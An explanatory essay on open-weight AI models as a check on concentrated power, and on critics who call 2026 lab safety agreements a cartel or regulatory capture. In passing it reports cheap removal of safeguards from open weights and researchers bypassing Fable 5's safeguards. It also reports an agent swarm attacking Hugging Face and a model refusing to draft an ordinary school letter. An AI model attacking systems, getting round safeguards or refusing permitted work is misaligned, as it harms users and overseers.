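# Open weights as a safeguard against concentrated AI power, and the distrust of safety agreements among closed labs

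## Background: open weights, closed models and the agreements in dispute

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Others keep them private and sell access to the model as a service. The choice between these practices has divided the AI industry for years. In 2026 it became linked to another dispute, over whether the leading companies should agree, among themselves or under government supervision, to test, restrict or slow their most capable models for safety.

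Many people defend open weights on principle, arguing that the world needs them to prevent anyone from monopolizing advanced AI. This anti-concentration case defines concentration of power as control over AI, or over what AI makes possible, by so few companies or states that others cannot check them. Advocates also speak of "democratization", which covers four different aims: widening who can use AI, who can build it, who can profit from it and who can govern it. Publishing weights clearly widens use, but its effect on the other three is disputed. People who worry about concentration tend to scrutinize any agreement among the leading companies.

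### Holding the weights and renting the model

A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, and the developer decides what to permit. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that training a large general-purpose model is expensive and difficult, and that a person with the weights gets the result without paying for the training. Running the model still requires compute, meaning chips and data centres, and the largest models need a lot of it.

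Anyone who has both can run the model privately, without an AI company seeing the requests or charging for them. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports a warning from congressional investigators that figures from services like OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, may badly undercount open-weight use because private use does not appear in their billing records.

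The holder can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the holder's own data. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a proprietary coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Airbnb told the same investigators that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" by comparison. Closed developers offer fine-tuning too, but on their own terms. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) reports that OpenAI requires customers to place their data on its servers and prohibits some kinds of training material. Meta also set terms in the licence for its open-weight Llama models, but they did not stop whoever produced "badLlama", a version without the original safeguards.

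Users of a closed model can also lose access to it. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and customers could only wait (Fortune, 2026). The episode worried governments too. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, relays a Financial Times story, based on unnamed sources, that British officials were assessing how losing access to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, would harm the country. A firm that has downloaded a model's weights is much less exposed to this risk because it can keep running the same model whatever the developer later decides.

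An open-weight release provides less than fully open source AI, which would also include the training data and the code and settings used to produce the model. With only the weights, an outsider can adjust a model but, as Nobel and colleagues stress, cannot retrain it from scratch or change its architecture.

A company counts as a closed lab if its most capable models are closed, even when it also publishes weaker ones, as OpenAI does.

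### What the developer gives up

A closed developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of customers who misuse the model. It can also fix a fault for every customer by replacing the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model loses these powers over copies that others run. It can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the old copies, which continue to work on other people's machines. It also cannot control who has the model or how they alter it, as CSET's analysts note, though observers can track a significant portion of the models in circulation through public model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face.

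Both sides accept that developers lose control of open weights once they release them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's statement on the subject that it is hard for developers to apply guardrails to open weights or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft and other companies, 2026), the main public letter in favour of open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Built-in safeguards do not solve the problem, because users can remove them. In 2024 Nobel and colleagues put the cost of doing so at under $200. That figure applies to the models of the time, and Amodei mentions promising research on safer open-weight models, but anyone who has the weights can keep trying to remove the safeguards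 indefinitely.

Safety advocates find it reassuring that the developer of a closed model can withdraw it from a criminal. The developer can also withdraw it from a rival or a country, which is much of what alarms people who fear concentrated power. According to Kahn, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The kinds of safety agreement

A safety agreement is a commitment by several developers to test, limit, delay or slow their models for safety reasons. Developers want others to join because a lab that holds back alone loses customers and its lead, and the world is hardly safer, since its rivals build the model anyway. Each lab might prefer that all slow down, yet none can risk going first. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)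 applies the term to the labs.

The mildest kind of agreement is joint testing, in which outsiders examine several developers' models on similar terms. The nearest real example dates from September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", a team from an outside AI testing body such as METR that would have ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Each company can drop its promise without the other's consent.

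Developers could also agree on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance at cyberattack, at which each of them must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works this way for a single company. *Coordinated pausing*, a non-binding proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme for several companies. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and each failed test would trigger a pause.

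Under restricted release, a developer offers a capable model only to some customers, or offers different customers different versions. In 2026, OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split the model into restricted tiers under government pressure, after officials found capabilities like those that had led to earlier restrictions on Anthropic. Fortune described the process as having few rules and little transparency.

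Pacing, the most ambitious of the four, means deliberately slowing progress at the frontier so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says that it would not halt training or technical progress, but that companies would take adequate time to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more exactly as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, interpreted it more loosely. He said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That version should trouble anyone worried about concentrated AI power, because the labs would keep getting stronger models while everyone else would not. So far, the main real example of pacing is a campaign for it, described below.

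Most of these are agreements only in a loose sense, because one company acted alone, two made matching promises, or a government pressured a developer. They also affect open weights in very different ways. Outsiders can test a model before its developer publishes the weights, and a pace limit could cover both open and closed models. But a developer can't restrict access to a model while letting anyone download its weights.

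### Cartel and regulatory capture

Critics bring charges of cartel behavior and regulatory capture against safety agreements, and often conflate the two. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree among themselves to limit output, prices or entry instead of competing. Regulatory capture involves the state, whose rules come to serve the firms they regulate instead of the public.

If three labs signed a contract not to release any model above some level of ability for a year, they would be limiting output, and a sincere concern for safety would not by itself exempt them from antitrust law. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support. That support might be an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that shields specified cooperation between competitors from liability.

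Without colluding, labs could still shut start-ups out of the market by persuading Congress to require a test that costs, say, a hundred million dollars, which a start-up might be unable to afford. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of this kind of regulatory capture. As Kahn summarizes his view, the company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to favour rules that burden frontier companies and spare smaller ones.

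A cartel and regulatory capture can occur together if firms first agree on a limit and then ask the government to impose it on everyone. If advocates of pacing bring in the government to answer the charge that firms are forming a cartel, they invite the charge of regulatory capture.

### The quarrel of 2026

These arguments are older than 2026, but within eleven weeks that summer and autumn they became a public fight among the largest AI companies.

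- 16 July: Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reported. The open-weight lag, the time that the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, suddenly looked short, and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI.
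- 24 July: A coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. By 2 August Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatory companies at 235.
- 27 July: Amodei replied for Anthropic, which had not signed, that it had never advocated a ban on open weights and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He was answering accusations, described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, that his company used safety concerns to defend its business.
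- 28 July: In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signers at launch, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for preparation and not for an immediate slowdown.
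- 10 August: Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a long essay in which he named control by a single government or entity as AI's biggest risk. Meta would resume releasing open-weight models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*.
- 12 September: Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which went beyond the July letter and called for an actual slowdown. He cited AI's growing part in building its own successors and an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Trump said no, as Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts.
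- 29 September: Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and legally unenforceable text on internal controls and outside auditors, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had also signed the July letter for open weights, so the camps overlap.

In November the argument over pacing moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and outlines a possible law that would include testing and auditing, pacing, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. If the law required pacing, the charge that the labs are acting as a cartel would be much weaker, but the charge of regulatory capture would be stronger. The elections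 of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers as eager to investigate AI companies but without a settled plan for what to enact.

The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. Officials have threatened sanctions over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, but as of mid-October they had not put any of the developers on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A month later, the administration was considering a rule that would only require American firms to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

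New restrictions applied to hardware instead. On 16 November the administration issued rules to limit remote access to advanced US chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief who had championed the July letter, had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Nvidia reinstated him after 11 days, but the affair strengthened the push in Congress for tighter chip controls.

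The congressional investigators published their findings later in the month. Uren reports that in August, 60 percent of American usage on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. One of the investigators' main recommendations was that the United States build up its own open-weight models. This is quite different from the ban that the July signatories feared, and it suggests that officials object mainly to where the models come from.

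Sacks summed up the dispute in August by writing that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei disputes this account of his view. He told the same critics that he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models and address their specific risks. Both beliefs could be true, since a technology could be dangerous when everyone has it and also when only a few people do. But developers of frontier models must either publish the weights or keep them private, and governments must decide which to allow.

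## The case for open weights as a check on concentrated power

People who make the anti-concentration case rarely set it out step by step. Put in order, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI gives economic and political power to whoever can use it fully.
2. Whoever controls access to it can use that power over everyone else.
3. The good intentions of those in control are no reliable check on them.
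4. Copies that nobody can recall give everyone else a way out.

Conclusion: developers should publish the weights of advanced models, and governments should let them.

### What the premises need

The argument for open weights loses most of its force if AI is only a useful product. Jeremy Howard (2023) admits this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, one of the fullest versions of the case. If AI's abilities level off, he writes, licensing frontier models would at worst be unnecessary and might hand a few firms a fairly valuable market, which society could live with. He worries that AI could instead become the most powerful technology in history. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes an argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that doesn't require AI to be that powerful. He compares AI with railways, oil and electricity,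 which changed who held power without superhuman intelligence. Safety advocates also accept that AI confers power, which is why they want to keep some models away from criminals.

Howard argues that having a model is very different from having an account with the company that runs it. Without that difference, control of access would not matter. A large AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm. A developer that has to promise safety can therefore offer the public only a narrow service, while people inside the company keep the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows.

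For gatekeepers to have power, their customers must also have nowhere else to go. When several labs sell comparable models, a customer refused by one can try another, so no lab has much power over anyone. Gatekeepers become powerful when one lab is far ahead, when the leading labs act together, or when one government can command them all. People who hold this view therefore pay close attention to agreements among labs.

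Konwinski's example of gatekeeping is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its product's answers when users appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected to the undisclosed changes in the model's behaviour, and Anthropic backed down. Konwinski's main complaint is that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

That reason to distrust good intentions would apply even to people who never abuse their position. Howard gives a more cynical reason. He argues that control of the best models will attract the people who most want power, and that organizations that began with the public good in mind will end up chasing profit. Mark Zuckerberg gives another in his August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that people's values conflict, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others and could not be benevolent to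 everyone, however well its makers designed it.

Courts, regulators and elections restrain powerful organizations without making them give away what they own, so the case for open weights also depends on these checks being too weak or too slow for AI. Howard argues that they are, because companies with the full models would know more than the governments trying to regulate them, and a board that licensed frontier models could become the most powerful group in the world. Zuckerberg has more faith in institutions. He writes that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases, but a lab that never published any weights could do the same.

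A copy of the weights gives people a way out only if they can run it and it is good enough to replace the model they have lost. Someone also has to keep publishing new models, because even one that nobody can take away becomes outdated.

Even if all this holds, the conclusion does not quite follow, because publishing weights gives everyone access, including people the developer had good reason to refuse. The argument also needs the premise that these people will do less harm than concentrated power would, or that everyone else can contain them with the same tools. Howard defends the second version. He writes that most people will use AI "to create, and to protect", and that society is safer when experts in computer security and biological weapons can all work with the best models. Much of the disagreement with safety advocates is over this unstated premise.

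### Monopoly, state control and control over belief

Advocates have at least three dangers in mind when they warn of concentrated power, though they tend to speak of them as one. Open weights help with some of these much more than others.

In their July 2026 letter, Microsoft, Nvidia and their co-signatories are mainly concerned about monopoly by firms. They want customers to keep control of their data, avoid depending on a single provider and use cheap specialized models for routine work. They also warn that a small number of closed models would each be a single point of failure. Open weights address these concerns fairly directly. A hospital that can run its own copy of a model can refuse a price rise, and a start-up can build on an open model, as Anysphere did. The weights do not come with compute, but the signatories separately ask policymakers to expand access to it for start-ups and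 researchers.

A state can abuse AI by denying people access to it or by using it against them. Open weights are good protection against denial, because officials need to pressure only one company to cut off a closed model, while an open-weight model may be running on thousands of machines they cannot find. Open weights offer much less protection against surveillance or propaganda, because the police can download the model too and usually have more compute than the people they are watching.

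Zuckerberg takes the risk of a totalitarian state seriously, and he proposes a private mode for AI assistants in which even Meta could not see what users do. But he also wants labs to give the government early versions of new models, along with engineers to help use them, and he accepts that officials might have an advantage for a time. This would reassure only someone who trusts the American government to obey the law. The July letter does not discuss abuse by the state.

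The third fear is about what people read and believe. Howard warns that if people get most of their information through a company's secret model, that company could shape their opinions and censor whatever it liked. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly wrote on X in October 2023 that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control everything people see online. Zuckerberg gives a much smaller example. He says one leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical.

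With open weights, people who dislike a model's opinions can retrain it, and researchers can test it for bias without asking the developer. But most people will never do either. They will use whatever assistant comes with their phone, and it will influence them whether or not its weights are public. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, warns that if everyone who uses AI ends up running a system that Meta designed, "even if it's fully open source, then we will have lost".

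Open weights protect people best when a company withdraws a model, either by choice or because a government forces it to. They protect people least against influence that users do not notice, because those users have no reason to escape it.

### From OpenAI's founding to the essays of 2026

OpenAI started out with a version of this argument. Its founding announcement as a non-profit (OpenAI, 2015) described AI as an extension of individual human wills that should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. The original wording was "as is possible safely", a condition missing from the company's present web page. Conn (2015) reproduced the press release with those words in *OpenAI Announced*, and they also appear in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

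In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, co-chair Elon Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. His co-chair, Sam Altman, wanted AI to be available to everyone instead of belonging to a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. Elektor Magazine quotes Altman as saying that humanity copes with the occasional "Dr. Evil" because most people are good, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad one. This assumes that the good AIs have time to respond. Outnumbering an attacker does not help much if the attacker can do irreversible damage in a day.

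OpenAI moved away from open release. In 2019 it withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2, which Howard calls an unusual decision at the time, and by 2023 it offered GPT-4 only as a service. Although it signed the July 2026 letter, its best models remain closed. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August Altman still voiced the original fear, that a handful of companies or people will control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He evidently no longer thinks the answer is to publish OpenAI's best models, a change that safety or money could explain.

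In July 2023, Howard responded to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of its contributors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Howard argues that nobody can keep powerful models under control, and that trying to do so would concentrate power. These claims seem to conflict, but they fit together because, in his view, only some people could get around the rules. Thieves could steal the weights through bribery or blackmail, and large companies and governments could train their own models for about $100 million, while everyone else would be left with the restricted service.

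Training costs have risen a great deal since then, and Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions. Far fewer organizations can afford this than Howard expected, which makes controls on development look more enforceable than he thought. It also means a smaller group can build these models, which was his main fear.

Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead of who develops it. People who cause harm would be liable for it. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. If AI could help someone make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would rather secure the printers than restrict the world's computers. He also thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by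 2043 below 1 percent. Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years, and anyone who shares that expectation can't also assume, as Howard did, that there is plenty of time.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a more economic case to Congress in June 2023. He testified that open-source AI spreads the gains by letting many small companies build with it. The July 2026 letter is closer to Delangue's argument than to Howard's, because its signatories write mostly about competition, costs and American leadership and hardly mention tyranny.

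Konwinski is mainly concerned about scientists. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do important work only by joining one of a few secretive labs. He thinks this would also hurt safety, because fields such as medicine and aviation became safer when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. He believes that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he explicitly rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale compute and access to state-of-the-art models.

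Konwinski's precedent is the internet, which grew on open protocols that anyone could use without permission. The comparison is limited because a protocol is a set of rules that costs almost nothing to share, while someone has to pay for each new generation of frontier models. He concedes that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest labs, and hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. If the commons worked, more people could build advanced AI, but the general public might go on renting models from companies much as it does now.

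Zuckerberg goes furthest in presenting wide distribution of AI as a form of safety. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Similarly, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

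The lawyer example works because a trial has two sides and a judge, so each side's advantage cancels out the other's. It fits computer security less well. Defenders can often repair software before anyone attacks it, but many organizations are slow to find flaws and install repairs. It fits biology worst, since having your own superintelligent biologist does not protect you from someone else's virus. Zuckerberg seems to recognize this. He offers no such thought experiment for biology and calls for extra humility. He turns instead to controls on physical materials, faster approval of cures, and a change of strategy if harmful cases begin to appear, although by then nobody could take back the weights that were already public.

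Open weights are also a smaller part of Zuckerberg's plan than his language about power suggests. He says Meta would mostly give people "personal superintelligence" through its own service, free or as cheaply as possible, and would release "some" open models. Howard would call that service a window onto a model that Meta still holds. In a passage that bears directly on safety agreements, Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

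Fight for the Future agrees with him about centralization but little else. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, argues that people need capable open models to defend themselves against those who could use AI to attack voting systems and benefits infrastructure, or to manipulate and cheat people. But Lane suspects Meta of copying Google's Android strategy, which was to win the market with free software and then add parts that only Google controls. He wants open models from many developers, and support for them that does not depend on corporate interests.

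Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives more weight to the risk of catastrophe than the other advocates here do. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he put the probability of an AI disaster at around 10 percent, yet he still opposed entrusting the technology to one supposedly responsible group. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as secure software, air filtering and better vaccines. Altman assumed in 2015 that the good majority could contain the bad minority, but Buterin thinks people have to work to make that true. His fear of concentrated power also doesn't lead him to oppose every slowdown. In a follow-up in January 2025, he considered a temporary worldwide cut in available compute, in case weaker measures such as legal liability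 were not enough.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the Trump administration provided a real example for these arguments when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that included its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department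 had sent the letter.

The order targeted foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved them on 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

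Officials had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that outsiders could not judge the dispute. Anthropic described the evidence against it as a verbal account of a narrow flaw, David Sacks said the company had refused to fix the flaw, and the government published neither a threshold nor a technical finding. Krikorian calls the order a new instrument of state power.

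Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian company Indusface, said that within ninety minutes the authorities had revoked a technology that people had paid for and built into their operations (Business Standard, *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, linked the shutdown to technological sovereignty (AM.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026). About 100 security leaders demanded that the government reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2 (Stan, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, 2026).

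Suppose a software company in Bangalore had downloaded Fable 5's weights on 10 June and had enough compute to run them. A letter to Anthropic would not have stopped its work. The company would also have kept the original model, whereas Anthropic's customers got back one with a new safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often. It would not have had to worry about a second shutdown either, even though the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

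An American company with its own copy might still have had to keep foreign employees away from the model. But the largest complication is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath. The filters that made Fable safer ran on Anthropic's machines, and users could have tried to train away the refusals built into the weights. Publishing Fable 5 might therefore have given users something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled humans. The government could not have withdrawn the model once it was published, even over a flaw that really was serious.

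In the week of the ban, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and GLM-5.2 followed days later with open weights. Krikorian claims that Mythos's capabilities were no longer confined to one American model, though he does not claim that the new models equalled it. He argues that export controls work on things that are in one place, so the order gained some time but added little safety. A somewhat weaker model that stayed available may have been enough for a customer who had lost access to Fable 5.

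The shutdown also widened the gap between the labs and everyone else. thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #4*, notes that no rule prevented the labs from developing stronger models in private while the public went without, and that the restriction probably freed up some resources for that work. Howard had predicted a similar division between people with full models and people with restricted ones, though here the state did more to create it than the company did.

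Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, argues that Anthropic had made the July letter's argument on its own behalf in June. That is partly right. Anthropic objected to a sudden and unexplained decision about who could use AI, but it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process. Krikorian, who writes about open-source AI, asked for something similar: a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Both wanted rules for when a model could be shut off. Someone who fully accepts the anti-concentration case wants models that can't be shut off at all, because a future government could ignore or change the rules.

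### Why it is a principle and not only a business strategy

Companies often have commercial reasons to support open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run them. A lab that trails the leaders may give up little revenue by publishing a model, and can gain users and goodwill. Such reasons can disappear, for instance when the lab catches up and could earn more by charging for access.

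The anti-concentration case does not depend on profit in this way. If it is sound, a lab should publish its weights even when a closed service would make more money. The argument applies most strongly to the leading lab, which has the most power over others and the most to lose by giving it up.

The argument also doesn't depend on who the gatekeeper is or how honest they are. Howard wrote in 2023 that he used GPT-4 and Bard every day and was impressed by them, but he still didn't want their makers to control the frontier. Konwinski describes many of the people who lead the closed labs as thoughtful and serious. Fight for the Future, by contrast, has tried to destroy Meta's business, but it also supports open models.

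Few of them apply the principle without exception, however. OpenAI originally added the word "safely", Konwinski doesn't support unconditional openness, and Zuckerberg promises to release only some models openly. These qualifications are sensible if some models are too dangerous to publish. But someone has to decide which models those are, and whoever decides becomes a gatekeeper with the power that advocates say people should distrust. An advocate can accept this and ask for a gatekeeper who answers to the public, or can reject all exceptions and accept the risk that dangerous models will be published.

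The principle also explains why assurances from the labs have so little effect on people who hold it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may all be sincere about safety. But if several labs agree to hold back a model, more people share control of it, and everyone else still depends on the labs' permission.

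## Why some open-weights advocates call safety agreements a cartel

Economists have long been suspicious of agreements among competitors, because firms that sell similar things usually earn more if they compete less. Such firms have often asked governments to help limit competition in the name of safety, quality or public order. Critics of the AI labs draw on this economic work, sometimes without naming it, when they call agreements to pace AI development a cartel or testing rules a form of regulatory capture.

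### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He treated regulation as a trade in which politicians offer the state's power to forbid and compel, and an industry offers votes and money. Each firm has enough at stake in a favourable rule to pay lobbyists to get it, while each member of the public loses only a little and may never learn that the rule exists.

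Stigler thought industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, control over who could enter the market, restrictions on rival kinds of product, and help in fixing prices. In one test, he examined the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking business from railways. The limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, where lorries competed best, and looser where farms had many lorries. Open-weight models compete with closed labs' services much as lorries competed with railways. If Stigler's theory fits AI, closed labs should want rules that burden open models. Stigler did accept that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry concerned.

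Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) why such rules so often have sincere supporters. His example was laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because anyone who wanted a drink on Sunday had to buy it illegally. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could quietly reward them for it, without the two groups ever having to meet. Motives are harder to judge in AI because the same company can play both roles. Anthropic, for example, employs people who fear a catastrophe and has investors who would profit from weaker competition.

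A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). Suppose a large lab charges $10 for some amount of AI use, and a new rule adds 10 cents to its costs and $2 to its smaller rivals' costs. The rivals raise their prices or sell less, some of their customers move to the large lab, and it can now charge $10.50. It earns 40 cents more on each sale. In general, the firm gains on each sale if its price rises by more than its average cost does. It can do this without driving its rivals out of business or losing money in a price war.

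### What a cartel needs and what pacing would supply

A cartel is harder to sustain than a lobbying campaign, because each member gains most by cheating while the others hold back. Stigler examined this problem in an earlier paper, "A Theory of Oligopoly" (1964). Economists now generally look for three conditions that help a cartel last: it has few members, they can catch anyone who cheats, and outsiders find it hard to enter the market and take their customers.

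A pacing agreement would have so few members that they could negotiate it in a single phone call. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, described Anthropic as one of four main American companies in the AI race. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of the other leading labs, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of it within hours. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, so that competing labs could discuss joint limits, did not help the labs' reputation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", though they too want a way to hold safety talks.

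The labs would also have specific things to limit. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the amount of compute used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. While a typical cartel restricts what it sells to raise prices, the labs would restrict what goes into their next models and could profit mainly by spending less.

The American Conservative's October 2026 article *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing appeals to labs because it would let them all cut spending together. Labs spend enormous sums on training because they fear that a competitor will overtake them. This motive fits OpenAI, whose losses the article describes as growing. It fits Anthropic less well, since Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, credits the company with two consecutive profitable quarters. Anthropic would instead gain because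 it is ahead and a slowdown might keep it there.

Embedded evaluators could make it easier to detect cheating on pacing commitments. Amodei calls them the key step in making those commitments verifiable and says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The American Conservative compares them with the published rates of American railways. The railways had tried to keep prices high, but individual companies kept offering secret rebates to win customers, so the railways lobbied for publication of rates, which let everyone see who was undercutting the rest. A lab that suspects its rivals of secretly racing needs the same reassurance as a cartel member, that the others are keeping to the agreement.

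The comparison is weaker in some respects. A railway's rates are its prices, while evaluators would look at training, safeguards and incidents, and could do so without telling one lab about another's prices or customers. But if the agreement capped training compute, checking that labs were safe would be almost the same job as checking that they were holding back.

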